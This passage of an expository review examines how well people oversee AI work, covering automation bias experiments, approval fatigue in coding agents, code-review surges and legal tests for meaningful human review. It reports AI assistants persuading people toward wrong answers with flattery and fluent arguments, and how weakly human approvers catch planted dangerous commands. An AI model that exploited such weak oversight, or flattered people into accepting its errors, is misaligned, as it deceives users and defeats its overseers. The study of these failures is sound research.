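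The work of checking an agent's opinions grows with the number it writes. Suppose an agent joins three deliberations a week and has written 156 opinions after a year. Its user then discovers that it has misunderstood her views on taxes. The mistake affects about 16 of the opinions, but she has to read all 156 to find them. At two minutes each, that takes more than five hours, and after two years it would take more than ten.

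Low and colleagues recommend dividing the memory into separate entries and linking each to the opinions it influenced. The user could then correct the entry on taxes and review only the 16 affected opinions, which would take about half an hour. A structured record might also make agents more accurate. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), replacing a full survey transcript with such a record raised the share of exact predictions from 57% to 62% in one round of data and from 56% to 63% in another.

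The platform would also need to ask the user why she is making a change. If the agent misunderstood her, the opinions it wrote were never hers, and all of them should change. If she has changed her mind, they were accurate at the time, and she might want to update only those in deliberations that are still open. Either way, a correction may come too late if the group has already acted on the result.

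### What people have reason to tell their agent

How well an agent represents someone also depends on what that person chooses to tell it. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, model this choice as a game between two people. Each person's agent asks for a mixture of what its user wants and the AI's default view:

λ × user's preference + (1 − λ) × AI's default

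The weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the user reveals more to their agent. The group's decision is the average of what the two agents ask for. Each user wants a decision close to their own preference, but revealing more takes effort. Revealing everything would take unlimited effort, so nobody does it.

How much people tell their AI agents depends on what the other person wants. Suppose the decision is a number from 0 to 10 and the AI's default is 5. If both people want 8, then under the formulas Chen and colleagues use in their simulations, each reveals two-thirds of the possible information. Both agents ask for 7, so the decision is 7, lower than either person wanted. If one person wants 8 and the other wants 2, each reveals eight-ninths. The agents ask for about 7.7 and 2.3, and the decision is 5, the same as if the two people had met in person.

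People can leave some of the explaining to others who agree with them, but not to their opponents. In a real deliberation, this could weaken a large group whose members all disagree with the AI's default in the same way, since each might assume the others' agents will make the case. Chen and colleagues still find that representatives can be worthwhile when taking part in person requires enough effort, because the effort saved then outweighs the loss of accuracy in the decision.

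In the model, people can withhold information but can't lie, though averaging the agents' requests gives them a reason to lie. Suppose four of five agents ask for 5 and the fifth agent's user wants 8. The decision is 5.6 if her agent truthfully asks for 8, and 6 if it asks for 10.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,947 simulated deliberations in which agents for invented people divided a budget among four priorities in AI policy. Agents told to state their user's wishes in numbers brought the final budget closer to those wishes, and the gain was larger when they were not told to exaggerate. Agents told to write longer messages or cooperate less also had more influence.

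Some of an agent's influence had nothing to do with its user. Agents had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 rather than any of the four other models. A fair deliberation would probably need to limit message length, vary the speaking order and give everyone the same model. People can also manipulate such systems, as Gudiño-Rosero found with AI-written consensus statements.

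### Can agents' deliberation change the people they represent?

Low and colleagues end by asking whether a Habermolt user, who is absent while the agents exchange views, might change her mind later if she reads the winning statement or a summary of what her agent did. If she did, researchers couldn't tell from the platform whether that reading was the cause, or whether she had read something elsewhere or her views had drifted over time.

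Anthis and colleagues had 746 Americans each use three methods to divide AI safety budgets, with a different topic for each method. Participants joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and speak for them, and gave their views to a single AI that wrote the budget alone. On average, they rated these methods 7.6, 6.9 and 6.1 out of 10, respectively. Their own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them, so being represented appeared to change their preferences nearly as much as taking part.

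But some of that movement would probably have happened anyway, because people rarely divide a budget exactly the same way twice. The study had no group that simply answered again after a pause. Preferences also moved when a single AI wrote the budget without any discussion. If most of the movement came from answering twice or from the interview, the 1.5-point difference could be a large part of the discussion's effect. Participants were also present throughout and rated the process as it went along, whereas a Habermolt user may never learn what the other agents argued.

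Habermolt could test this with its own users. After a deliberation, it could send a random half of them the best argument against the opinion their agent submitted, and send the others only a notice that their agent took part. A month later, it could ask everyone the original question again. The argument would take less than a minute to read, and anyone it persuaded could then correct their agent.

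## Experiments on reviewers who are hurried, tired or overloaded

Few Habermolt users correct their agents. A test could show whether users are checking by inserting some opinions that misrepresent them and seeing whether they object. Experiments on reviewers work this way. The researchers know which items are wrong, so they can measure how much a reviewer's approval depends on the content of the item.

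### What an approval is worth

The summary example measured sensitivity by subtracting the approval rate for a flawed plan from the rate for a sound one. Dividing the rates instead gives a ratio that shows how far an approval should change anyone's mind:

chance of approving a sound item ÷ chance of approving a flawed item

An approval multiplies the odds that an item is sound by the ratio of the reviewer's approval rate for sound items to their approval rate for unsound ones. At a ratio of 1, the reviewer approves both at the same rate, so an approval is no evidence that the item is sound.

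Suppose 20 out of 1,000 documents are flawed, and reviewers approve all the sound ones.

| Flaws the reviewer catches | Approval ratio | Documents approved | Flawed share of those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 998 | 1.8% |
| 80% | 5 | 984 | 0.4% |

The reviewer who catches 10% of flaws is hardly better than no reviewer. But the last two reviewers approve 99.8% and 98.4% of documents, so it is hard to tell them apart by approval rate alone, which is often all that a workplace records.

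The ratio doesn't measure how much good work a reviewer rejects. A reviewer who approves half of the sound documents and a tenth of the flawed ones also scores 5, but sends back 490 sound documents. The ratio also depends on the kind of flaw, since someone who spots every arithmetic mistake may never notice a missing argument.

### Following an AI that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. People may follow a mistaken instruction, or overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) describes a broader habit, "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and stop reasoning about the question. Using a calculator isn't cognitive surrender, because the user still decides what to calculate.

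The researchers gave 1,372 people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Most participants could consult a chatbot set up to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. The table shows how often people who consulted the chatbot followed its answer.

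| | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.16 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 1.08 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.93 |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 1.10 |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.60 |

If an AI is right half the time, a ratio of 1.16 means that 54% of the answers people accept are right.

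These ratios probably exaggerate the AI's influence. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. Accuracy is a better measure. In the first study, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong, including puzzles on which they never consulted it. They were also more confident (77% compared with 65%), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

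The time limit clearly harmed people's own reasoning, cutting their accuracy without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%. It may also have made them worse at telling good advice from bad, but the drop in the ratio from 1.08 to 0.93 could be due to chance. Rejecting a wrong answer is only useful if one can find a better one. When people under time pressure consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one 6.2% of the time, compared with 37.1% with pay and feedback.

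No other team seems to have repeated these experiments exactly, but two later studies with different tasks had similar results. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. They chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In another, where the advice appeared automatically, the rate of declining fell from 35% to 1%.

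In the last experiment, paying people ten cents for each right answer and deducting ten for each wrong one helped only a little. With these incentives, people who had AI advice declined to answer 7% of the time, compared with 39% for people without AI. This matters for review because a reviewer who can't judge an item should pass it to someone who can. However, nearly all the advice was wrong, so the study can't show how well people distinguish good advice from bad.

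### Answering first, and being talked out of it

People who see a machine's answer before forming their own may anchor on it. Having them answer first doesn't always protect them. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had participants answer 30 questions about science, logic and probability and rate their confidence. An AI then discussed five of the questions with each participant, for up to five minutes per question. Depending on the group, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions.

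When participants learned the correct answer after each discussion, they went along with the consistently helpful AI 67% of the time and the consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%. Although they had committed themselves in advance, participants couldn't tell from the conversation alone which AI was misleading them.

Fluent explanations seem to make it even harder for reviewers to tell right answers from wrong ones. Conversations with an AI persuaded people much more than a bare statement of which answer was correct, but arguing for the truth gave the AI an advantage only when people had been very confident to begin with. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The news article *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a 2021 study in which explanations could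 make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. If an explanation raises acceptance of right answers from 60% to 80% and of wrong ones from 30% to 50%, the approval ratio (right to wrong) falls from 2 to 1.6, even though the reviewer has more to read.

People in the debate experiments also answered first, but they then read both sides and mostly changed their minds for the better. Reading only one persuasive side is therefore probably a bigger problem than reading AI arguments in general.

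### Rare errors and long sessions

In most of these experiments the AI was wrong at least half the time. A useful AI makes far fewer mistakes, and rare mistakes are harder to catch. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for targets in simulated baggage scans. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that participants missed 7% of the targets when half the scans contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Assuming they cleared every harmless bag, the approval ratio fell from 14 to 3.3.

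*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people demand more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from something else hardly changes. (Researchers call that ability "sensitivity". The approval ratio depends on both sensitivity and how much evidence people demand.) The increase in evidence demanded was very large on average, and no smaller among radiologists and security officers than among novices. However, smaller studies reported larger increases, which may mean that some unimpressive results went unpublished.

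Some of this shift toward wanting better evidence is sensible, because most suspicions turn out to be false alarms when flaws are rare. Fewer flaws also get through overall. In 1,000 of Wolfe's scans, people would miss 35 targets if half the scans contained one, but only 3 if 1% did. Approved items are therefore safer when flaws are rare, even though the reviewer's approval is less informative.

An accurate AI may also lead people to look less carefully. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a mock AI drew boxes around letters it had supposedly identified as targets. The more accurate the boxes were, the more often people accepted one around the wrong letter. As AI improves and makes fewer mistakes, reviewers may therefore catch a smaller share of them.

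The effects of long sessions on people who review AI output are much less clear. Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s showed that people watching a dial for occasional irregular jumps miss more of them after the first half hour. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If that is right, a break might help more than an instruction to try harder. Shaw and Nave's participants solved only seven puzzles, and those of Jones and colleagues had only five short conversations, so neither study shows how reviewers perform after several hours of work.

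### Remedies and what they cost

Immediate feedback improved people's judgment in both of those studies, but Caruso and colleagues found that it makes people more reluctant to report rare targets. This is probably because feedback teaches people how common errors are, so they learn to doubt an AI that is wrong half the time and to relax with one that is wrong once in a hundred times. Feedback also requires knowing the right answer, which is rarely possible on the day a reviewer approves real work.

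Planting errors can get around both problems, because it makes flaws seem more common and provides some items with known answers. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people searched for letters hidden among similar ones. In one experiment, mixing 50 planted targets into 150 real displays raised the detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. In another, planting targets of one kind did not help people detect a second kind. Planting arithmetic mistakes in budgets would therefore probably not help a council member notice that a summary has left out sixty letters from residents.

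Fifty planted items for every 150 real ones add a third to the reviewer's work. In about the same time, a second reviewer could check a third of the real items. If the second reviewer also caught 68% of flaws and the two made independent mistakes, detection would rise to 75.3%, practically the same as with planted items. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also reports that planting test cases was no better than having two people examine each scan. But Becker and colleagues note that studies disagree about whether double checking reduces the effect of rarity, perhaps because the second person misses the same things.

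The main advantage of planted errors may be that they measure how often a reviewer catches flaws. Someone who catches 34 of 50 planted flaws probably catches between 54% and 79% of flaws of that kind. Airports already use this method. They insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and retrain screeners who miss too many.

Other remedies aim to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. Communications of the ACM describes an experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which about 200 online workers faced obstacles to a quick response, such as a checklist or a timer. When the AI was set up to be wrong, they did better than people who got explanations, but they disliked the obstacles. de Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, adds that the benefit went mainly to people who already enjoy thinking hard. In visual search,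 slowing people down doesn't seem to be enough. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed rare targets, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms.

The least demanding remedy is a warning, which takes seconds to read. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that a warning made non-experts less likely to adopt an AI's bias in a simulated medical task. However, de Jong expects repeated prompts of any kind to lose their effect, as computer security warnings do.

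A 30-second pause on each of 200 items takes an hour and 40 minutes. Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can take even longer. If a task takes ten minutes by hand and checking an AI draft takes three, doing both takes 13 minutes, which is slower than working without the AI. A reviewer might instead write down only the main conclusion she expects, but the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that this gives limited protection.

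The extra time these remedies take reduces the speed-up from AI. In the example of the 100-hour deliberation, cutting people's part to three hours made the process 27 times faster. Planted errors that add a third to those three hours would lower the speed-up to 21 times, and a remedy that doubles them would lower it to 15. Even 15 is well above the 3.3 achieved without shortening people's part, so a remedy is worth the extra time if it restores people's judgment.

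Giving reviewers fewer but harder cases could save time. Suppose AI screening picks out 100 of the 1,000 documents, and these contain 15 of the 20 flawed ones. The flawed share rises from 2% to 15%, which should make the reviewer more alert. If she catches 80% of those 15, she finds 12, as many as someone who reads all 1,000 documents and catches 60% of the flawed ones. Even if each selected document takes three times as long to review, she needs only 30% of the time.

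Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement directly, and it may not work as well as the arithmetic suggests. De Jong describes an earlier experiment in which people engaged with such prompts when they felt able to reason for themselves and otherwise relied on the AI. People presumably feel least able to reason for themselves in hard cases, so they would be more likely to rely on the AI there.

### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

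All these remedies rely on reviewers knowing the work well enough to recognize a mistake. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewers will lose this knowledge, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in a 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation" that operators of automated systems lose practice and are least prepared when the system fails and they have to take over.

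*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and contains no new experiment. The studies behind its claim, and others like them, mostly measured people who used AI to do a task:

- **Doctors.** *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a study of 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI, 795 of them before the clinics introduced an AI that spots polyps and 648 afterwards. The study, by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), found that the share in which doctors detected a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. It was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.
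- **Students.** *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) found that generative AI cut the time students spent on math problems and how much they learned from them. Earlier tools such as calculators and spreadsheets had not had that effect on learning.
- **Writers and programmers.** Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who write essays with AI, and programmers' own reports that they lose touch with the code they have to review.

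They infer from these findings that months of approving an AI's work would make someone worse at judging it. That is plausible, particularly for people who stop doing the work themselves. But a careful reviewer has to do some of the reasoning that a student avoids by having AI solve a problem. A direct test would randomly assign staff to spend six months either reviewing AI drafts or doing the same work by hand, and then have everyone check documents with planted errors.

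They also describe a feedback loop that nobody has yet measured. Developers use people's approvals to train AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could produce smoother and less informative output, which would make careful review harder.

One of the three objections the paper answers is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize a long series of actions, and that AI is changing too fast for people to adapt. The claim about adaptation is weak because no study has followed reviewers long enough to show whether they adapt. De Jong similarly points out that researchers have mostly tested the remedies in single sessions.

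Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with those who say better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem, but point out that people need the same declining skills to use these tools. The experiments on explanations support their caution. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to schedule breaks, rotate reviewers and have them regularly do the work without AI. Working without AI is the most direct protection against losing skill, but it gives up some of the time the AI saved.

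The third objection is that well-aligned AI will make human oversight unnecessary. The reply is that this hasn't been demonstrated, that regulations currently require oversight, and that training on people's preferences can't replace oversight if people prefer agreeable answers.

### A sharp threshold or a gradual decline?

Average performance mostly declines gradually. Caruso and colleagues found that people's reluctance to report a target grows roughly in proportion to the target's rarity. However, most of their data come from tasks in which 2–5% of items contained a target. Very few come from tasks in which less than 1% did, and a good AI's errors might well be that rare.

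A smooth average can hide large differences between people. In Shaw and Nave's second study, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and whether it was right made no clear difference to their accuracy. Among the rest, those without a time limit got 80% right when the chatbot was right and 20% when it was wrong. If people moved from the first group to the second a few at a time, average accuracy would fall slowly even though each person had changed abruptly.

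*Counting the Bandages* (2026) found abrupt changes of this kind in an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, that checked AI drafts. The reviewer was told that looking up one line took three minutes and that missing an error would lose ten hours. Checking everything took 27 minutes, so it saved time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. As the stated error rate rose, the average amount of checking increased smoothly, but in almost every individual review the AI checked either everything or nothing, and it switched from nothing to everything near the break-even point.

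We don't know whether people do the same, but if they do, improving an AI could let more flawed drafts through. Suppose the share of drafts that are flawed falls from 5% to 4%. A reviewer who follows this rule stops checking, so the share of flawed drafts that get through rises from zero to 4%, and the approval ratio drops to 1. This still takes less time than checking everything, because missed errors add an average of 24 minutes per draft and a full check takes 27.

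The reviewer could also do a single lookup. In the same tests, this caught 32% of the errors, because the reviewer was fairly good at guessing which line to check. At that rate, one lookup is worth its three minutes if at least 1.6% of drafts are flawed. If 4% are flawed, it would save a net of nearly five minutes per draft and keep the approval ratio at about 1.5.

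## Records of approval at work, and legal tests for meaningful review

Employers, unlike experimenters, usually don't know which items are flawed. But their records cover years of decisions with real consequences, and some come from workplaces where the volume of items grew far beyond what anyone could read.

### Affidavits by the thousand

In many US states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. It files an affidavit in which someone with personal knowledge of the records swears to what the borrower owes. After the housing crash, mortgage companies needed so many affidavits that a few employees signed them all day, which became known as robo-signing. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month without verifying their contents. If he did nothing else in a 160-hour month, he had about 58 seconds for each.

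GMAC suspended evictions in 23 states in September 2010. Its parent company called the problem procedural and said it had found no inappropriate foreclosures. In 2011, US banking regulators reported on about 2,800 foreclosure files from 14 companies and partly agreed. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the companies generally had the documents they needed. But a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower was on active military duty or had just filed for bankruptcy.

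Most of the affidavits were probably right that the borrower had stopped paying, but the signatures were useless as a check because Stephan would have signed the wrong ones too. In 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement over this and other misconduct.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

At the health insurer Cigna, doctors used software to reject claims in bulk. According to a 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a program called PxDx compares each bill with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. If the two don't match, a company doctor can reject the claim without opening the patient's file. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

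Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours of work, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims, which would take 40 hours at the average speed, and two others rejected at least 143,000 between them.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It said that PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews happen after treatment, so nobody is refused care. It also says that automation gives its doctors more time for complex cases, according to an interview carried by OPB. In that interview, the ProPublica reporter Maya Miller replied that PxDx does approve matching claims automatically,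 but that her story was about the 300,000 claims it didn't approve.

Cigna could also argue that its medical staff did the real checking earlier, when they decided which tests suit which diagnoses. If the list is good, a doctor has little reason to reconsider every case, just as a resident can endorse a planning procedure without working through each decision. But a list leaves out any facts that nobody thought to include. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test, and on appeal said his records showed no previous deficiency, although he needed the test to find out whether he had one. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor ruled that it had been necessary.

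Appeals correct few such mistakes. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial, and at that rate 95 of every 100 wrongful denials would stand even if every appeal succeeded. A low number of successful appeals is therefore weak evidence that few denials were wrong.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) says the case depends on whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that state law requires, or only a person can. Cigna says the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works, and a judge has given it a partial win, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. The case was still open in August 2026, when both sides filed a joint stipulation asking for more time.

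### What users let AI agents do

AI agents can ask for approval dozens of times a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

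Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They have views on the questions a plan raises, while most permission requests concern routine commands that are probably safe. Rejecting a plan is also a better use of attention, because it can prevent dozens of unwanted actions at once.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

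Combining these results with Anthropic's other figures gives approval ratios like those from the experiments on reviewers.

| | Approve ordinary requests | Approve dangerous requests | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, early in a session | 97% | 83% | 1.2 |
| People, after 50 or more requests | 97% | 95% | 1.0 |
| Automated check | 99.6% | 11% | 9 |

The ratios are only rough, because the first column comes from real users and Anthropic's own employees, and the second from the testers. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than someone whose files are at risk. The people who reached 50 requests may also have clicked fastest from the start. And Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Still, careful reviewers would have caught far more than one in seven clearly dangerous commands.

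Mitchell and colleagues, among others, use the term "approval fatigue" for this tendency to stop paying attention to what one is approving. Perplexity and Anthropic described it as a core vulnerability when a US standards agency consulted companies on the security of AI agents. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or high-impact actions should go to people for approval.

As people gain experience, they approve fewer actions individually. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they have switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development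 but barely exist anywhere else* points out that the increase in interruptions is small. If experienced users also give the agent longer jobs, they may be interrupting less often per action.

Programmers can also check the finished code instead of each command, and can undo many mistakes. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface are irreversible. Clicking "approve" without much thought therefore does little harm for most requests, but programmers may carry the habit over to the few where it could do serious harm.

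Anthropic responded by taking people out of most of these decisions. Since August 2026, the automated check has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. They might pay more attention when they see fewer and riskier requests, but the published tests don't show whether they do.

### Twice as much code

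The most detailed record of reviewers under pressure comes from a software company whose technology chief told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes become part of the product.

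| | Before the target | By spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. On these figures, roughly nine times as many pull requests as before received no human review. The number that received written comments from a person also rose, by about two-thirds, so reviewers were doing more work than before but covering a smaller share of the code.

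The share of pull requests that were reverted (undone by a later change) declined slightly. If human reviewers had been holding back a lot of bad code, one would expect many more reverts. This is good evidence against the view that quality collapses as soon as people stop reading most of what AI writes. One possible reason is that the automated reviewers caught what people used to catch. Another is that people who approved changes without comment had never caught much, so little was lost when they stopped looking. He and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations.

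Reverts are also a crude measure of quality, because someone has to notice the problem and choose to undo the change rather than repair it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to understand slows down everyone who works on it later without causing a revert. Repairs did increase faster than other work. At the level of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer were 2.6 times what they would have been without AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. The extra fixes may have corrected new mistakes, or old ones that nobody previously had time to fix. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than a new feature, which is mildly reassuring.

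Changes labeled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval than other changes of the same size by the same author. They drew about 9% more comments but no more rounds of revision. The slowest tenth of changes that received written comments took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, 114 at its peak, and 73 in 2026. These figures include time spent waiting, so they reflect delays in the queue and don't measure how carefully anyone read. The company shortened the average wait by letting more changes skip the queue.

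Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined code reviews at 224 organizations that develop AI. For changes with no sign of AI use, the share that received a human review stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026. But human comments per thousand lines fell by more than half for these changes, and by almost two-thirds for changes with signs of AI use. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code, so the total number of comments may not have fallen.

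Accounts that submit changes in bulk got much less attention, and people reviewed fewer than 30% of their changes in the latest period. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by a person and an AI were closed without an explicit review. These joint pull requests went through faster and with less scrutiny when they came from contributors without responsibility for the code than when they came from core members.

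Reviewers increasingly use AI to cope. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers said they use it to understand pull requests and 25% said they use it to decide which changes within a pull request deserve their attention. Using AI to understand changes saves time on all of them, while using it to choose which ones to examine is the kind of selective checking the screening models describe.

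### Which records reveal a rubber stamp?

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because nearly everything may deserve approval. A short review time doesn't prove it either, because an expert may recognize a routine case at once, or someone else may have tested the work already. Rarely correcting an AI is just as ambiguous, as on Habermolt, where few users ever revised an opinion. Comparing cases that a careful reviewer would treat differently is more informative.

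| Sign of rubber-stamping | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|
| Long or difficult items take no more time than short, easy ones | Someone else already checked the difficult ones |
| Approval comes faster than anyone could read the item, or before the reviewer opens it | The reviewer read it elsewhere |
| Time per item halves when the volume doubles | The new items are simpler |
| Reviewers approve planted errors | The planted errors are unlike real ones |
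| Careful second reviews of a random sample overturn many approvals | Reasonable people disagree about such cases |
| Reviewers can't explain what they approved | They have forgotten, or are nervous |

The first two need no information about errors, so an employer could look for them in records it already has. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person can read about 950 words in four minutes. A reviewer who spends four minutes each on a one-page request and a 20-page file can't have read the whole file.

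Time targets can create this pattern. Cigna's dashboards listed how long each type of case should take, according to a later investigation republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Requests for advance approval of expensive treatments were supposed to take four minutes, hospital discharge decisions four and a half, and most drug requests between two and five. A former Cigna doctor said colleagues told her they couldn't do the cases well in four minutes.

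Reviewers can also have good reasons not to spend more time on harder tasks. On Anthropic's programming interface, people were involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks have many more steps, so approving each one is less practical, and people may be checking the result instead.

Bodkin and colleagues warn that statistics like these can only help an auditor decide where to look, because neither a stable nor a falling comment rate proves whether reviewers understand the code. They propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of work at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI's help. Several people could answer for different parts, and nobody would have to explain why a model behaves as it does, since often nobody in the field can. If the team failed, the company would have to pause any release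 that depends on the work until somebody understood it.

An audit like this tests understanding rather than sensitivity, so someone may describe a system well and still have missed the mistake in it. But people who can't say what they approved almost certainly didn't check it, and knowing that an auditor might ask would give them a reason to read it.

### What the law asks of a reviewer

European law has had to decide when a person's involvement in a decision counts. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, a law authorizes or the person has explicitly agreed to. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention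 and contest the outcome.

Under guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee click "approve". The review must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must consider all the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The UK regulator's guidance adds that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they assessed its output, the decisions may count as solely automated. Under this approach, a high approval rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, but the company would need to explain it.

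In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumer loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The rule can therefore apply to an organization even when a person at another company makes the final decision.

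In the same year, an Amsterdam appeals court applied a similar test to Uber, which had closed drivers' accounts for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases. The court concluded that their role had been little more than symbolic, since Uber had not shown what the reviewers knew or were qualified to judge.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Another article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them to December 2,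 2027 for most stand-alone systems, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

Bodkin and colleagues note that Article 14 doesn't specify how much the overseers must understand. Mitchell and colleagues add that such frameworks contain little about whether people can realistically do what is asked of them at every decision. A reviewer needs competence, authority and access to the data to catch mistakes. Anthropic's testers presumably had all three, and most still approved the dangerous command.

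### Do these rules protect anyone?

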